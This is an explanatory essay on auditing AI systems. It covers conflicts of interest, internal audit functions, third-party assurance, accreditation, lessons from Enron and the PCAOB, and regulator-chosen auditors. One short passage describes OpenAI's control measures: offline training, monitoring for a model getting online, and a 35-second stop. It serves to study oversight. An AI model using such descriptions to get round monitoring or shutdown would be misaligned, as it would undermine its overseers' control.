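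*An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* cites Sloane and colleagues for the view that readers must question the credibility of internal audits, because companies benefit from doing well in them. It also cites the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa, who wants companies to have both internal and external audits, with the external ones ideally done by a new certifying authority. Distrusting internal audits as public evidence is not a reason to do fewer of them.

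### Judging one's own work

Self-review is a separate problem from the wish to please. Suppose a firm designs a developer's tests for dangerous knowledge, and the developer later asks it to audit whether those tests are adequate. To report that they are not, the firm would have to admit that it sold a poor product. Even a firm willing to do so may miss the weakness. If it left out multi-part questions, for example, the assumption behind that choice will probably still seem reasonable during the audit. A 2026 California law forbids AI auditors from judging their own work, and accounting rules restrict the consulting that auditors may do for the companies they audit.

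Fees can also compromise an audit when there is no self-review. If a firm earns $50,000 for the audit and $500,000 a year for other work for the same company, a harsh audit puts the larger sum at risk. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* describes a related case in the European Union's rules for auditing large online platforms. The final text included a sentence, absent from the first draft, stating that the conflict-of-interest provisions should not exclude firms that have audited the company's accounts. Such a firm would not be reviewing its own work, because it did not build the algorithm, but it may have a long and profitable relationship with the company.

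The same rules let the main auditor subcontract specialised parts of the job, such as examining how an algorithm works. "Who Holds AI Auditors to Account" questions whether the final report would always faithfully reflect a specialist's negative opinion, and the main auditor may not have the expertise to check the specialist's work. The main auditor's independence doesn't ensure that the specialist who ran the tests has much say in the conclusion.

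Self-review happens inside companies too. Schuett (2023) writes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who develop a model often also test it during training. They have strong incentives to finish and release the model quickly, so they may play down a worrying result without realising it. Some companies have a separate team run further tests before release, which reduces this problem, but the company still has the final say on how to interpret the results.

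### What thorough internal work looks like

Much of the most useful work on an AI system can only happen inside the company, though calling that work quality assurance can sound like a demotion. Employees can examine the training data and earlier versions of the model, and they can do it before release, when no fault has yet harmed anyone. Raji and colleagues built their 2020 framework around these advantages. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google.

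The framework has five stages, and each leaves a set of documents behind.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for and whom it could harm | The product team's requirements and statement of principles; the auditors' ethical review and social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, and start listing possible failures | A map of the people involved, an overview of the system, a review of its design history, notes from interviews |
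| Artifact collection | Check that the product team's paperwork exists | A checklist; "model cards" and "datasheets", which describe the model and its training data |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results; a chart ranking each risk by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and decide what to do | A final risk analysis, a repair plan, a file of the design history, a summary report |

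The list of possible failures comes from safety engineering, where it is called a failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers go through a design part by part, asking how each could fail and what would follow. Aircraft and medical device makers have long used the method, but the paper reports no known earlier use of it for ethical risks in AI products.

They illustrate the stages with an invented consulting company and its two customers. One wants software for a photo booth that takes a picture when someone smiles. At the scoping stage this looks harmless. During mapping, the auditors realise that the booth may fail to photograph autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling. The datasheet then shows that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under, and tests confirm that the software works less well for underrepresented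 groups. At the end, the team might retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off unless a customer turns it on. The company could then approve the product.

The other customer wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child dead. The auditors might advise the company to abandon the project. An external auditor who arrives after release can't prevent the harm the tool has already done.

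The framework would have caught some of what Sloane says auditors miss, because it begins with the product's purpose and includes interviews with the people who built it. However, both cases are hypothetical, so they show how the process should go but not how a company under pressure would follow it. The auditors also measure the product against AI principles that the company wrote itself. Raji and colleagues don't say which products a company should audit or how large a difference between groups is acceptable, though they note that engineers will ask for a threshold.

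The main weakness of internal audits is that the auditors share an interest with the company they examine. The paper acknowledges that staying objective is challenging and warns against audits becoming "simply acts of reputation management". Internal audits have helped to control risk in aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals, but regulators in those industries also impose other checks, and the paper concludes that internal audits are only one part of such a system.

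### An audit unit that reports to the board

Raji and colleagues use the term "internal auditors" for people who work closely with the product team and help write its repair plan. Schuett reserves the term for a permanent unit that does not take part in such work and reports to the board.

The argument for an internal audit unit starts with the board's dependence on executives. Outside directors work part-time and know mostly what executives tell them, which may be what the executives think the directors want to hear. For example, a chief risk officer might report that a model is below the threshold for dangerous capabilities. The head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust that report, including whether the test omitted an important capability or the staff who ran it had a deadline to meet.

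Schuett thinks this matters particularly for frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Several have promised to pause development or release if their safeguards are too weak for what a model can do. A pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. An internal auditor could attend the meetings where staff decide this, interview them afterwards and read the documents. An outsider with access only to the finished model would not learn how the decision was made.

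The internal audit unit could also give whistleblowers a place to report concerns. An engineer who believes a model is dangerous may fear being fired for speaking to the press, and the details may be too dangerous to publish. Internal audit could take the concern to the board, which would reduce both risks.

Schuett's evidence comes mainly from other industries, where studies associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Well-run companies may be more likely to set up internal audit units, so the association doesn't show that the units caused these results. From public information at the time, no frontier AI developer seemed to have such a unit, so there were none to study in the AI industry.

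Internal audit also has drawbacks. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. Managers can informally influence a unit that is officially independent. Few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett responds to these objections by calling for outside auditors as well, and eventually for regulation, because developers should not "grade their own homework".

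*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) addresses practical questions that Schuett left open, such as how often the unit should work, how much technical information it needs, and whether to staff it with employees or contractors. Employees make it easier to protect secrets, while contractors may be more independent. The paper suggests that such units could help companies meet their duty to assess systemic risks under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

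### Internal review at OpenAI

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards during research, staff use and public release. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes some of these safeguards. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

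Reviewers need something to examine. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these documents would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments that the nuclear and aviation industries use to show that something is safe. OpenAI described this as an aspiration that AI developers cannot yet meet with the rigour of those industries.

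Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of the company's own leaders, recommended safeguards. Senior management could accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversaw those decisions.

This committee has used its power. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had many other times asked for more information before a final review. None of the hired auditors described so far in the HireVue, pymetrics and Facebook cases could postpone a product.

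But the case also shows why internal review cannot replace external audit. People outside OpenAI learned of the two delays from testimony in a lawsuit. Customers cannot tell from a release whether the committee examined the model closely or approved it with little scrutiny, and the company is not obliged to tell them. Under the separation proposal, the 35-second stop and the safety reviews are quality assurance, and the committee's work is board oversight. Schuett's internal audit unit would add another layer by telling the committee how reliable the information it receives is.

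### When "assurance" means almost the opposite

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes assurance from audit, but defines the terms differently. In its definition, an audit examines a system's outcomes, usually after release, to determine what is wrong with the system. Assurance examines both the outcomes and the process that produced them, can begin before anyone has written any code, and is meant to help the company improve. The paper treats an audit as one part of assurance.

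Kim and colleagues' assurance professional therefore resembles Carrier's consultant. Yet they also want the work to build trust between the public and the company, and to be done by third parties to avoid conflicts of interest. They define "third party" unusually loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, this would include an employee from another department.

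The assessor first identifies the people in six roles, from the executives who wanted the system to the people it affects. The assessor then interviews them about each stage of the system's life, beginning with whether AI was a sensible solution at all, and collects data, code and documents. Using a detailed scoring guide, the assessor rates the process and the outcome separately at each stage, on a scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". The system as a whole receives one of four grades. The lowest, adapted from financial auditing, means that the assessor did not have enough access to judge. Including this grade is sensible because a company that withholds evidence would receive a poor grade instead of a vague report.

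Two of the researchers tried the method on real systems. At a large private company, they interviewed four people about a tool for labelling business documents. Managers had pushed for the tool to show that they were doing something with AI, and the designers had not properly consulted the staff who would use it. One employee described "building something that no one was asking for". The staff received it badly in testing, and the company never deployed it. An early review might have saved the cost of building it.

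The researchers interviewed seven people at a public agency about a tool for allocating housing assistance. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, so some knowledge had been lost. One user wanted to know how the model affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out.

These are the kind of worthwhile findings that quality assurance should produce. They are modest evidence for the method, and Kim and colleagues call them exploratory. The researchers used the first trial to revise the method, and the tool they examined in it was already out of service. They did not collect data, performance figures or documentation in either trial, so they have barely tested the half of the method that judges outcomes. The research centre that funded the work has sponsorship from PwC, a large accounting firm that could benefit from a market for AI assurance.

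The researchers also showed the method to six experts, who mostly found it clear and complete. One thought it was too general, and another thought it was less suited to general-purpose AI. A lawyer at a car company could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because they thought internal teams know the business better. Two experts wanted the assessor to keep working with the company as a partner and help it move up the scale.

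Such a partnership may persuade companies to take part, but it makes the grades harder for outsiders to trust. Under the method, an assessor recommends improvements and can return later to see whether the company made them. If the assessor recommended a way of monitoring the housing tool and the company adopted it, the assessor would partly be grading their own advice at the next assessment. A company could safely use the method for quality assurance, but to publish the result as an audit, it would need a different assessor for the final grade.

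### Can one assessor do both jobs?

In a 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, gave outside assessors three possible functions, which it called confirmation, robustness and supplementation. For confirmation, an assessor reruns the developer's tests, examines whether they measure the right thing, or checks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. For robustness, the assessor chooses its own methods for testing the model. For supplementation, the assessor provides expertise or extra staff, for example by designing a test in a field where the developer has no specialists.

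A practical argument for this flexibility is that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely, as the Forum observes. A developer that needs to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may have no employee with the right knowledge, and the few biologists best qualified to write the test may also be the best qualified to review it. If regulators barred anyone who had ever helped a developer from auditing one, the most capable assessors might choose the better-paid testing work over auditing.

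The Forum's own examples suggest where to put the limit. Suppose a laboratory writes questions about pathogens for a developer, a new model scores just below the danger threshold, and the developer asks the laboratory to confirm the result. The laboratory can rerun the questions and check the scoring without much difficulty. But a confirmatory review should also establish whether the questions measure the ability to make a weapon or merely knowledge of microbiology. The laboratory wrote the questions, so judging them would be self-review.

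Another laboratory could judge the questions. The first laboratory could still review the developer's tests for hacking ability without reviewing its own work, as long as it had no part in designing them. But it would still have a financial reason to keep the developer happy. Doing the review before any testing work wouldn't remove that reason, because the laboratory may hope for a testing contract afterwards.

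An assessor can also lose its independence over time. It might begin with its own test, separate from anything the developer uses. If the developer then adopts that test for every later model, the assessor can no longer confirm the developer's results without judging its own design. Even a confirmatory review can create this problem, because the Forum recommends reviewing test designs early, while the developer can still change them, and a reviewer who suggests changes has a stake in the finished test.

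One organisation can do both quality assurance and audit, but not on the same test, and readers of its reports need to know what else the developer pays it for. This is less strict than Carrier's ban on advice and would leave more assessors available. However, someone has to keep track of who designed what, and the developer has little reason to do that voluntarily.

The Forum doesn't call any of this auditing, and its report excludes wider AI auditing and checks of legal compliance. It also says third-party assessment should complement internal safety work, not replace it. This position is compatible with the separation proposal if developers are as careful with these terms. But "third-party assessment" covers all three functions, and it sounds independent whichever one the assessor performed. A developer that says outside experts assessed its model should also say whether they wrote its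 tests or checked them.

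## The case for regulating auditors as a profession

A developer has little reason to keep a record of its assessors' conflicts of interest, so some reformers want a regulator or professional body to do it. They also want the auditors themselves to be audited. Doctors, lawyers and accountants must pass examinations before they practise, follow a code of conduct, and risk losing their licence if they break it. But in most places anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, and one who sells a company a careless report can go on working for others.

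### What auditors said about their own work

*Who Audits the Auditors?* combines a catalogue of the field with interviews with ten leading figures and an anonymous survey. The survey received 152 replies, including some from campaigners, academics and regulators. Only 56 of the respondents had ever taken part in an audit, and 90 were in the United States. The figures for auditors' own practices are usually based on 43 to 46 answers, so small differences between them mean little.

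Auditors mostly did statistical work. About 78% tested a system's accuracy or fairness on sample data, and the same share checked the quality of the training data. Only about half examined how the company had built the system, or whether people could report harm or appeal against a decision. About a quarter looked at protection for whistleblowers. Just 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools, and an internal audit lead at a social media company said there were "literally no standards". Without shared standards, if two auditors reported different results for two hiring tools, a buyer could not tell whether the tools differed or only the auditors' methods did.

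The researchers also found that auditors shared little evidence of their work. About 65% said they tested for bias against combinations of groups, such as Black women, but very few shared an example. Most respondents thought auditors should publish at least some of their work, yet when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their process, only seven sent any documentation and four sent results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements. O'Neil said companies would not hire her if she demanded disclosure.

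Publishing audits did not harm an auditor's standing. Every auditor whom several respondents named among the best had published at least one. But an auditor who insists on publishing may lose the job to one who doesn't. A rule requiring every auditor to publish would remove this disadvantage, which is one of the better arguments for regulation.

Auditors had little power over the companies they examined. Four in five had recommended changes that a company never made, and 65% had no commitment from the company to fix problems by a set date. They ranked companies' reluctance to be audited and the cost of an audit as their biggest obstacles.

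Respondents largely agreed that governments should act, but they disagreed about how.

| Question | Where most agreed | Where they split |
|---|---|---|
| Should the law require AI audits? | 95% said yes | 53% wanted them only for high-stakes systems, 42% for all systems |
| Should the law require disclosure of the results? | 82% said yes | 42% wanted the full code, method and outcomes, 39% only the main figures |
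| Should the law define what an audit is? | No majority worth the name | 47% wanted an explicit definition, 53% only standards and guidelines |
| Who should regulate AI audits? | 73% preferred separate agencies for each industry | |
| Who is responsible for bias in a bought-in tool? | 86% said both the seller and the customer | |

The split over definitions reflects two reasonable fears. O'Sullivan, who by then ran the auditing start-up Parity, worried that if the law required "audits" without defining them, disingenuous firms would rush to supply them. O'Neil worried that lawmakers would write too narrow a definition. Respondents also disagreed about whether a bias audit can look only at outcomes and ignore the code. Overall, 74% rejected that idea, compared with only about a third of in-house auditors.

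The researchers made six recommendations:

1. Require both the makers and the users of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards.
2. Tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them.
3. Require disclosure of the main findings, so that others can review them.
4. Set up a standard way to report harm, and make auditors consider those reports.
5. Involve the people a system is most likely to harm.
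6. Evaluate auditors formally, and possibly accredit them.

Regulating auditors as a profession was unpopular with respondents. When they ranked 13 possible government measures, 75 of them put the accreditation of auditors last. Self-interest may be part of the reason, since people who sell audits might prefer laws that make companies buy them to laws that test the sellers. It can't be the whole explanation, because 96 of the respondents had never done an audit. The researchers saw two dangers in accreditation, that it could become a rubber stamp and that it could shut out journalists and campaigners. ProPublica, for example, had no auditing licence when it investigated COMPAS. A law could avoid the second danger by restricting only who may carry out legally required audits, so that anyone could still test systems independently.

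The researchers kept the recommendation to accredit auditors because many auditors doubted the rigour of their peers. They suggested that a professional organisation, a public agency or an international standards body could do the accrediting, but did not choose among them.

### Certificates before agreement

Three years later, auditors still disagreed about what their job was. For *Going pro?*, a joint study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 auditors, model testers and people involved in standards or training. Nearly all saw some benefit in certification, which shows that a person is competent, and accreditation, which does the same for an organisation. The study deliberately included people who run certification schemes, so its findings don't prove that opinion had shifted since 2022.

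The interviewees agreed that an auditor needs to know about technology, law and risk management. Because hardly anyone has mastered all three, they preferred teams of specialists. They disagreed about what the teams should do. People who had worked in finance insisted that "audit" has a precise legal meaning, while others used the word because it was convenient when talking to customers. The technology was also changing. One interviewee thought that the methods for testing AI agents, which act on their own, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

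They also disagreed about who should certify auditors, and many suggested their own organisation. Several bodies already train or certify people, including ForHumanity, the auditing firm BABL AI and the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Customers may struggle to tell these certificates apart. One interviewee, who had a stake in certification, admitted that some "just look nice". Experienced auditors may not bother to get one, in which case a certificate could become a sign of inexperience.

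Groves and colleagues propose certifying people separately in areas such as technical testing, risk management and law, and perhaps making them renew their certificates, as British toxicologists do every five years. Separate certificates would reflect some of the variety in the work, and renewal would help keep certificates up to date with the technology. Certification would do much less to make auditors independent, because an examination can test whether an auditor understands statistics but not whether they will report a bad result to a company that might hire them again. Two interviewees therefore wanted regulators to be able to punish certified auditors who break the rules.

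### Certifying the certifiers

One part of AI auditing already has rules for the auditors. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and controls an organisation uses to govern its use of AI. A company can hire a certification body to confirm that it meets the standard. In July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 added requirements for these certification bodies. ISO (2025) explains that the new standard supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, because judging AI requires specialised knowledge.

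The contents list of the new standard, ISO/IEC (2025), includes conflicts of interest, staff competence, outsourcing, complaints, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. A mandatory annex covers how long an audit should take. Without such a rule, a certifier could win customers by offering a cheap, quick audit.

Suprema, a company that makes fingerprint and face recognition systems for controlling who enters a building, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in July 2026. A certification body examined its policies, lines of responsibility and risk controls. A national accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent, and accreditation bodies check one another under an international agreement. More certifiers are entering the market. The accounting and advisory firm Aprio gained its accreditation in July 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify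 Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026). Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) reports that the annual count of management certificates includes ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time, and that the count covers only certificates from accredited certifiers.

This is a working system for auditing auditors, but the standard they certify against covers how an organisation governs AI, not how well a product performs (Lagonsin, 2026, *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*). A door scanner could fail to recognise dark-skinned employees even if its maker held a valid certificate.

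Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues also complained that the standard often requires a process to exist but not to be any good. One said that a company could comply with some criteria by doing very little or an enormous amount: "I could build a Walmart between the two." Better certifiers cannot fix this, because even if they apply the standard perfectly, they still have to pass the company that did very little.

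IEC (2025) describes certification as a third-party activity, but the company being certified normally chooses and pays its certifier, so strictly speaking this is a second-party audit. This arrangement puts pressure on the certifier to please its customer. Rules on conflicts of interest may reduce that pressure, but they leave the arrangement in place.

### What changed after Enron

Reformers usually look to financial auditing for a stricter model, particularly to what the United States did after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had exaggerated its profits and hidden debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work. It had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who advised colleagues on accounting rules, objected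 to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen took Bass off the account.

Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as the company came under investigation, and in June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but the firm had long since stopped auditing public companies.

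Accountants in 2001 had most of what AI auditors lack, including examinations, licences and detailed standards. The large firms also inspected each other. Deloitte reviewed Andersen, Enron's auditor, in 2001 and gave it a clean report at around the time Enron collapsed. This suggests that certificates and a professional code will not be enough for AI auditing, because accountancy had both when Enron failed.

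Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which took the inspection of auditors away from the profession. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. The board inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. It gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies, so it does not depend on fees from the firms it inspects.

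The act also put a committee of independent directors, instead of the company's managers, in charge of hiring and paying the auditor. Three of the act's main rules have fairly clear counterparts in AI auditing.

| Rule for financial auditors | Problem it addresses | What an AI version might require |
|---|---|---|
| A firm may not also keep the company's books, design its financial computer systems or do its internal audit | Auditors judging their own work, or protecting a larger consulting fee | A firm that wrote a developer's safety tests could not audit them |
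| The lead partner and the reviewing partner must hand over after five years | Auditors growing too close to the company | A developer would get a new lead auditor every few years |
| A public board inspects finished audits | Careless work that nobody notices | Officials would reopen some AI audits and check the evidence |

None of these rules is as strict as it sounds. An audit firm may still sell tax advice and some other services to a company it audits if the committee of directors agrees. Only the partners have to rotate, so the firm can audit the same company for decades.

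Some of the rules would also be harder to apply to AI. Few people can test the most advanced models, so a developer that had to change its lead auditor regularly might soon run out of new ones. Inspectors can reopen a financial audit years later because the invoices and bank statements still exist. To repeat an AI test, they would need the same version of the model. The developer may have replaced that version within weeks, so a regulator would have to require someone to keep a copy.

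### What the inspectors found

The board's inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers, and check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The board's staff reported that 34% of the audits inspected in 2021 lacked enough evidence. The share rose to 40% in 2022 and 46% in 2023, more than 20 years after Enron's collapse, before falling to 39% in 2024. The four largest American firms did better, at 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024.

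These figures show that a profession with mature standards, strict licensing and regular inspections still does a lot of inadequate work. They do not mean that nearly half of all company accounts were wrong. The inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, and an auditor can fail to collect enough evidence for accounts that are accurate.

Some firms also tried to cheat. KPMG, one of the four largest, hired people from the oversight board and used the board's confidential information to learn which audits it would inspect. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the board, fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on internal training tests. In 2022 it fined Ernst & Young $100 million after finding that employees had cheated on exams, including the ethics part of the accountancy qualification, and that the firm had withheld evidence from investigators.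 The Ernst & Young case is a warning for any plan to certify AI auditors by examination.

Some governments, including China's, would not let the American board inspect audit firms on their territory, even when those firms audited companies listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign firms that the board could inspect. The firms open to inspection were more likely to warn that a company might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ from those that don't in ways the study could not fully account for, but the result suggests that auditors are more willing to report bad news when someone may check their work.

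So the precedent supports inspection more than it supports professional status. The high failure rates reflect badly on auditors, but the public knows about them only because an outside body inspected the audits. Nobody can give a comparable figure for AI audits, and there is no reason to assume it would be lower. An inspectorate also needs lasting political support. In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to abolish the oversight board and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, although the proposal did not survive in the Senate.

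### The objection that it is too soon

Business groups in California have argued that AI auditing is not ready for this kind of regulation. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations wrote a joint letter opposing AB 1405, the bill to create a state register of AI auditors. In the letter, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked comprehensive standards for audits, robust rules of professional conduct, and enough resources for such complex work.

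Others besides business lobbyists have noticed this. Bramwell (2026) complained in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois's new AI safety law describes "a profession that does not exist".

Suppose two registered auditors examine the same hiring tool. One uses the four-fifths rule and passes it. The other tests whether the tool predicts job performance equally well for men and women, and fails it. Both methods are defensible. Reid Blackman, who runs an AI ethics consultancy, said in the 2022 interviews that no system can be fair by every measure at once, so somebody has to make an ethical choice. Without a standard, the auditor makes that choice. A regulator could not discipline either auditor, because neither broke a rule. The company would hire the first one and advertise that a state-registered auditor had approved its product. Companies could already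 shop around for a favorable auditor, and registration would make that problem worse by adding the state's authority to the result.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and the accounting firm EY, develops this argument in a letter against a related bill, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). The bill proposed state recognition for organisations that verify AI systems. The alliance objected that applicants would not have to show a minimum level of experience, a record of similar work, accreditation under a recognised scheme, or independently validated methods, even though customers and courts would treat recognition as a sign of quality. It also feared that officials would favour particular methods before anyone knew which were best, and argued that legislators should first decide which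 uses of AI need an outside check.

The worry about misleading labels has some support. Groves and colleagues cite a British poll in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before sale. People who assume that the government has checked a product are unlikely to read the small print on an auditor's registration.

Regulation could also leave the market to the firms that can best afford to comply. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that this had largely happened under the European Union's Digital Services Act, because its demanding audit requirements favoured the four largest accounting firms. The alliance's proposals might have a similar effect. In a young industry, a rule that only firms with an established record may register would keep out many specialists.

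### Which comes first, the standard or the duty?

The committee drew the opposite conclusion from the trade associations' letter. If audits should not be required because nobody has settled who may conduct them and what standards they must apply, then a law that starts to settle these questions looks like a remedy. The associations listed what they wanted to see, including certification, independence, a duty of confidentiality, and legal consequences for misconduct. The law provides much of this for other professions, and legal consequences would seem to require a law.

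Supporters of early regulation also argue that standards rarely mature until people have to use them. An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues suggested announcing that annual audits would become mandatory in 2027, which would give the industry a couple of years to prepare.

The history of financial auditing supports the case for regulating AI auditors as a profession. The Securities Act of 1933 required American companies to have independent accountants certify their accounts before selling shares to the public, but the accounting profession did not adopt its first general set of auditing standards until 1948. Between those years, a drug company called McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented about $19 million of its assets, including inventory in warehouses that did not exist. Its auditors had not inspected the inventory because normal practice did not require it, and in 1939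 the profession told its members to start doing so.

This example shows that a legal duty can produce better standards, but for several years investors relied on audits that left out an obvious check. The fraud, rather than the law itself, prompted the profession to add it.

Groves and colleagues offer a counterexample from the car industry. A Volvo engineer designed the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and the company gave up its patent rights and tested the belt in crashes. Other manufacturers adopted it, and governments later made seat belts compulsory. But everyone agrees that a passenger should survive a crash test, while AI auditors are still arguing about what a good result would be. In the same industry, Volkswagen programmed its cars to cheat in official emissions tests, and it took a regulator to expose the fraud.

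The AI industry's own record partly supports both sides. Standard-setters wrote ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006 even though no general law required companies to be certified, and the Business Software Alliance notes that the same international committee has published more than 20 AI standards. The field now has standards, but the best-developed rules for auditors cover audits of management processes, which a company can often pass without showing that its products work. Voluntary effort has done much less to settle how an auditor should test a hiring tool or a chatbot and what result should count as a failure.

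On present evidence, the objection is right about competence. If a state declared today that certain people were qualified to judge whether any AI system is safe, it would be asserting something that auditors themselves dispute. Nothing in the record of financial auditing suggests that a licence would make up for the missing methods.

The objection is much weaker against rules of conduct. In July 2026 SB 813 listed five things for officials to consider before removing an auditor from the register: failure to follow appropriate standards, misrepresentation in a report, conflicts of interest, inadequate records, and conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's integrity or competence. Officials do not need to know the best measure of bias to punish an auditor who invents a test result or conceals a consulting contract. They can also require auditors to keep the evidence for each finding, so that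 an inspector can later see what they did. Andersen's failures at Enron were largely failures of conduct, and AI auditors could already commit all of them.

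## The case for auditors the company does not choose

An auditor can favor the company in every judgment call without breaking a rule of conduct, by testing an easy case, accepting a vague answer or describing a serious fault as moderate. Rules of conduct are much less effective against this leniency than against invented test results. The hope of being hired again encourages auditors to be lenient, so some reformers want to stop companies from choosing their auditors.

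In Laux and Sutcliffe's *Powerful Platforms Should Be Regulated* (2022), an interview about the European Union's plans for auditing the largest online platforms, the Oxford researcher Johann Laux warned that auditors might have to "play ball" to get hired, because there would be so few clients. The auditors would also depend on the platforms for data, which academics need for their careers, and a data scientist's best-paid next job would probably be in the industry under audit. Laux and his co-authors call this "audit capture". He compared it to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when three credit rating agencies with over 90% of the market gave inflated ratings to subprime mortgages to increase their revenue. Concern for their reputations mostly led the agencies to copy each other. The final European law still lets platforms choose their auditors, as Verfassungsblog's *Auditing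 Platforms under the Digital Services Act* points out.

### Lessons from other industries

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compared American audit systems, including those for toys, organic farms, nursing homes and company accounts. In every system, auditors had some right to see confidential information. Wherever a company chose and paid its own outside auditor, the auditor also needed accreditation. A toymaker, for example, can choose the laboratory that tests its toys, but the laboratory must be accredited. AI companies usually choose and pay auditors who have neither accreditation nor a right to see confidential information. Raji and colleagues think such an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company auditing itself if the company also sets the scope and little happens afterwards.

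They also reviewed research on what happens when the inspected party chooses the inspector. Car owners who can choose tend to pick lenient inspectors, and they are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed their car. An honest station therefore loses customers to a lax one, even though emissions tests, unlike most AI audits, have a numerical limit. In a study of nearly 17,000 audits of factories and other suppliers, monitors were also more lenient at places they had inspected before.

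### How the proposed system would work

Raji and colleagues propose several institutions, each meant to remove one way a company can influence its audit. Suppose a company sells landlords a program that scores rental applicants and sometimes attributes a stranger's criminal record to one of them.

Rejected applicants in several cities would report the error to a national incident database. Officials would notice the pattern and order an audit, so the company could no longer avoid one or submit its best product instead. American drug regulators already use reports of side effects in this way, and researchers have found that complaints about nursing homes predict their performance at later inspections. But some groups seldom complain. People in low-income and minority neighbourhoods, for example, are less likely to report problems with their streets, so officials would have to seek out reports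 from such groups. Applicants would also need to know that a program had scored them.

The officials would then set a precise question, preferably one taken from existing law. Raji and colleagues suggest asking whether an advertising platform violates particular provisions of the Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased. A precise question makes it harder for the company to steer the auditor towards an easier one, and makes the answer more useful to a court.

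A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay for the work, so that the auditor no longer depended on the company for its fee. An oversight board, modelled on the one Congress created for accountants after Enron, would discipline bad auditors. It would also decide whether to require auditors to rotate or to bar them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

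Raji and colleagues consider lack of access to data and systems the most serious weakness in AI auditing. Under their proposal, the board might vet the auditor, and the company would have to provide whatever the audit question required. The company could still protect its trade secrets. In the US government's face recognition tests, for example, companies run their models through a special interface, so the testers can measure performance without receiving the model.

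Access is less useful if the company controls what the auditor finds. When the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers monitored factory working conditions, managers screened some of the information and interviews in advance, and a researcher concluded that this helped explain why the audits missed major violations. Advance notice can also distort an audit. Patients at 205 English hospitals found them cleaner during inspection periods. Given a month's warning, the rental-screening company might correct the records of the applicants who had complained without fixing the fault.

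Accreditation is meant to stop an audit's result from depending on who does the audit. In one study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to a state licence, because licensing reduces the number of practitioners and the evidence that it improves quality is mixed. They would open accreditation to journalists, law firms and campaign groups as well as academics. An auditor could lose accreditation for selling the rental company's secrets to a competitor.

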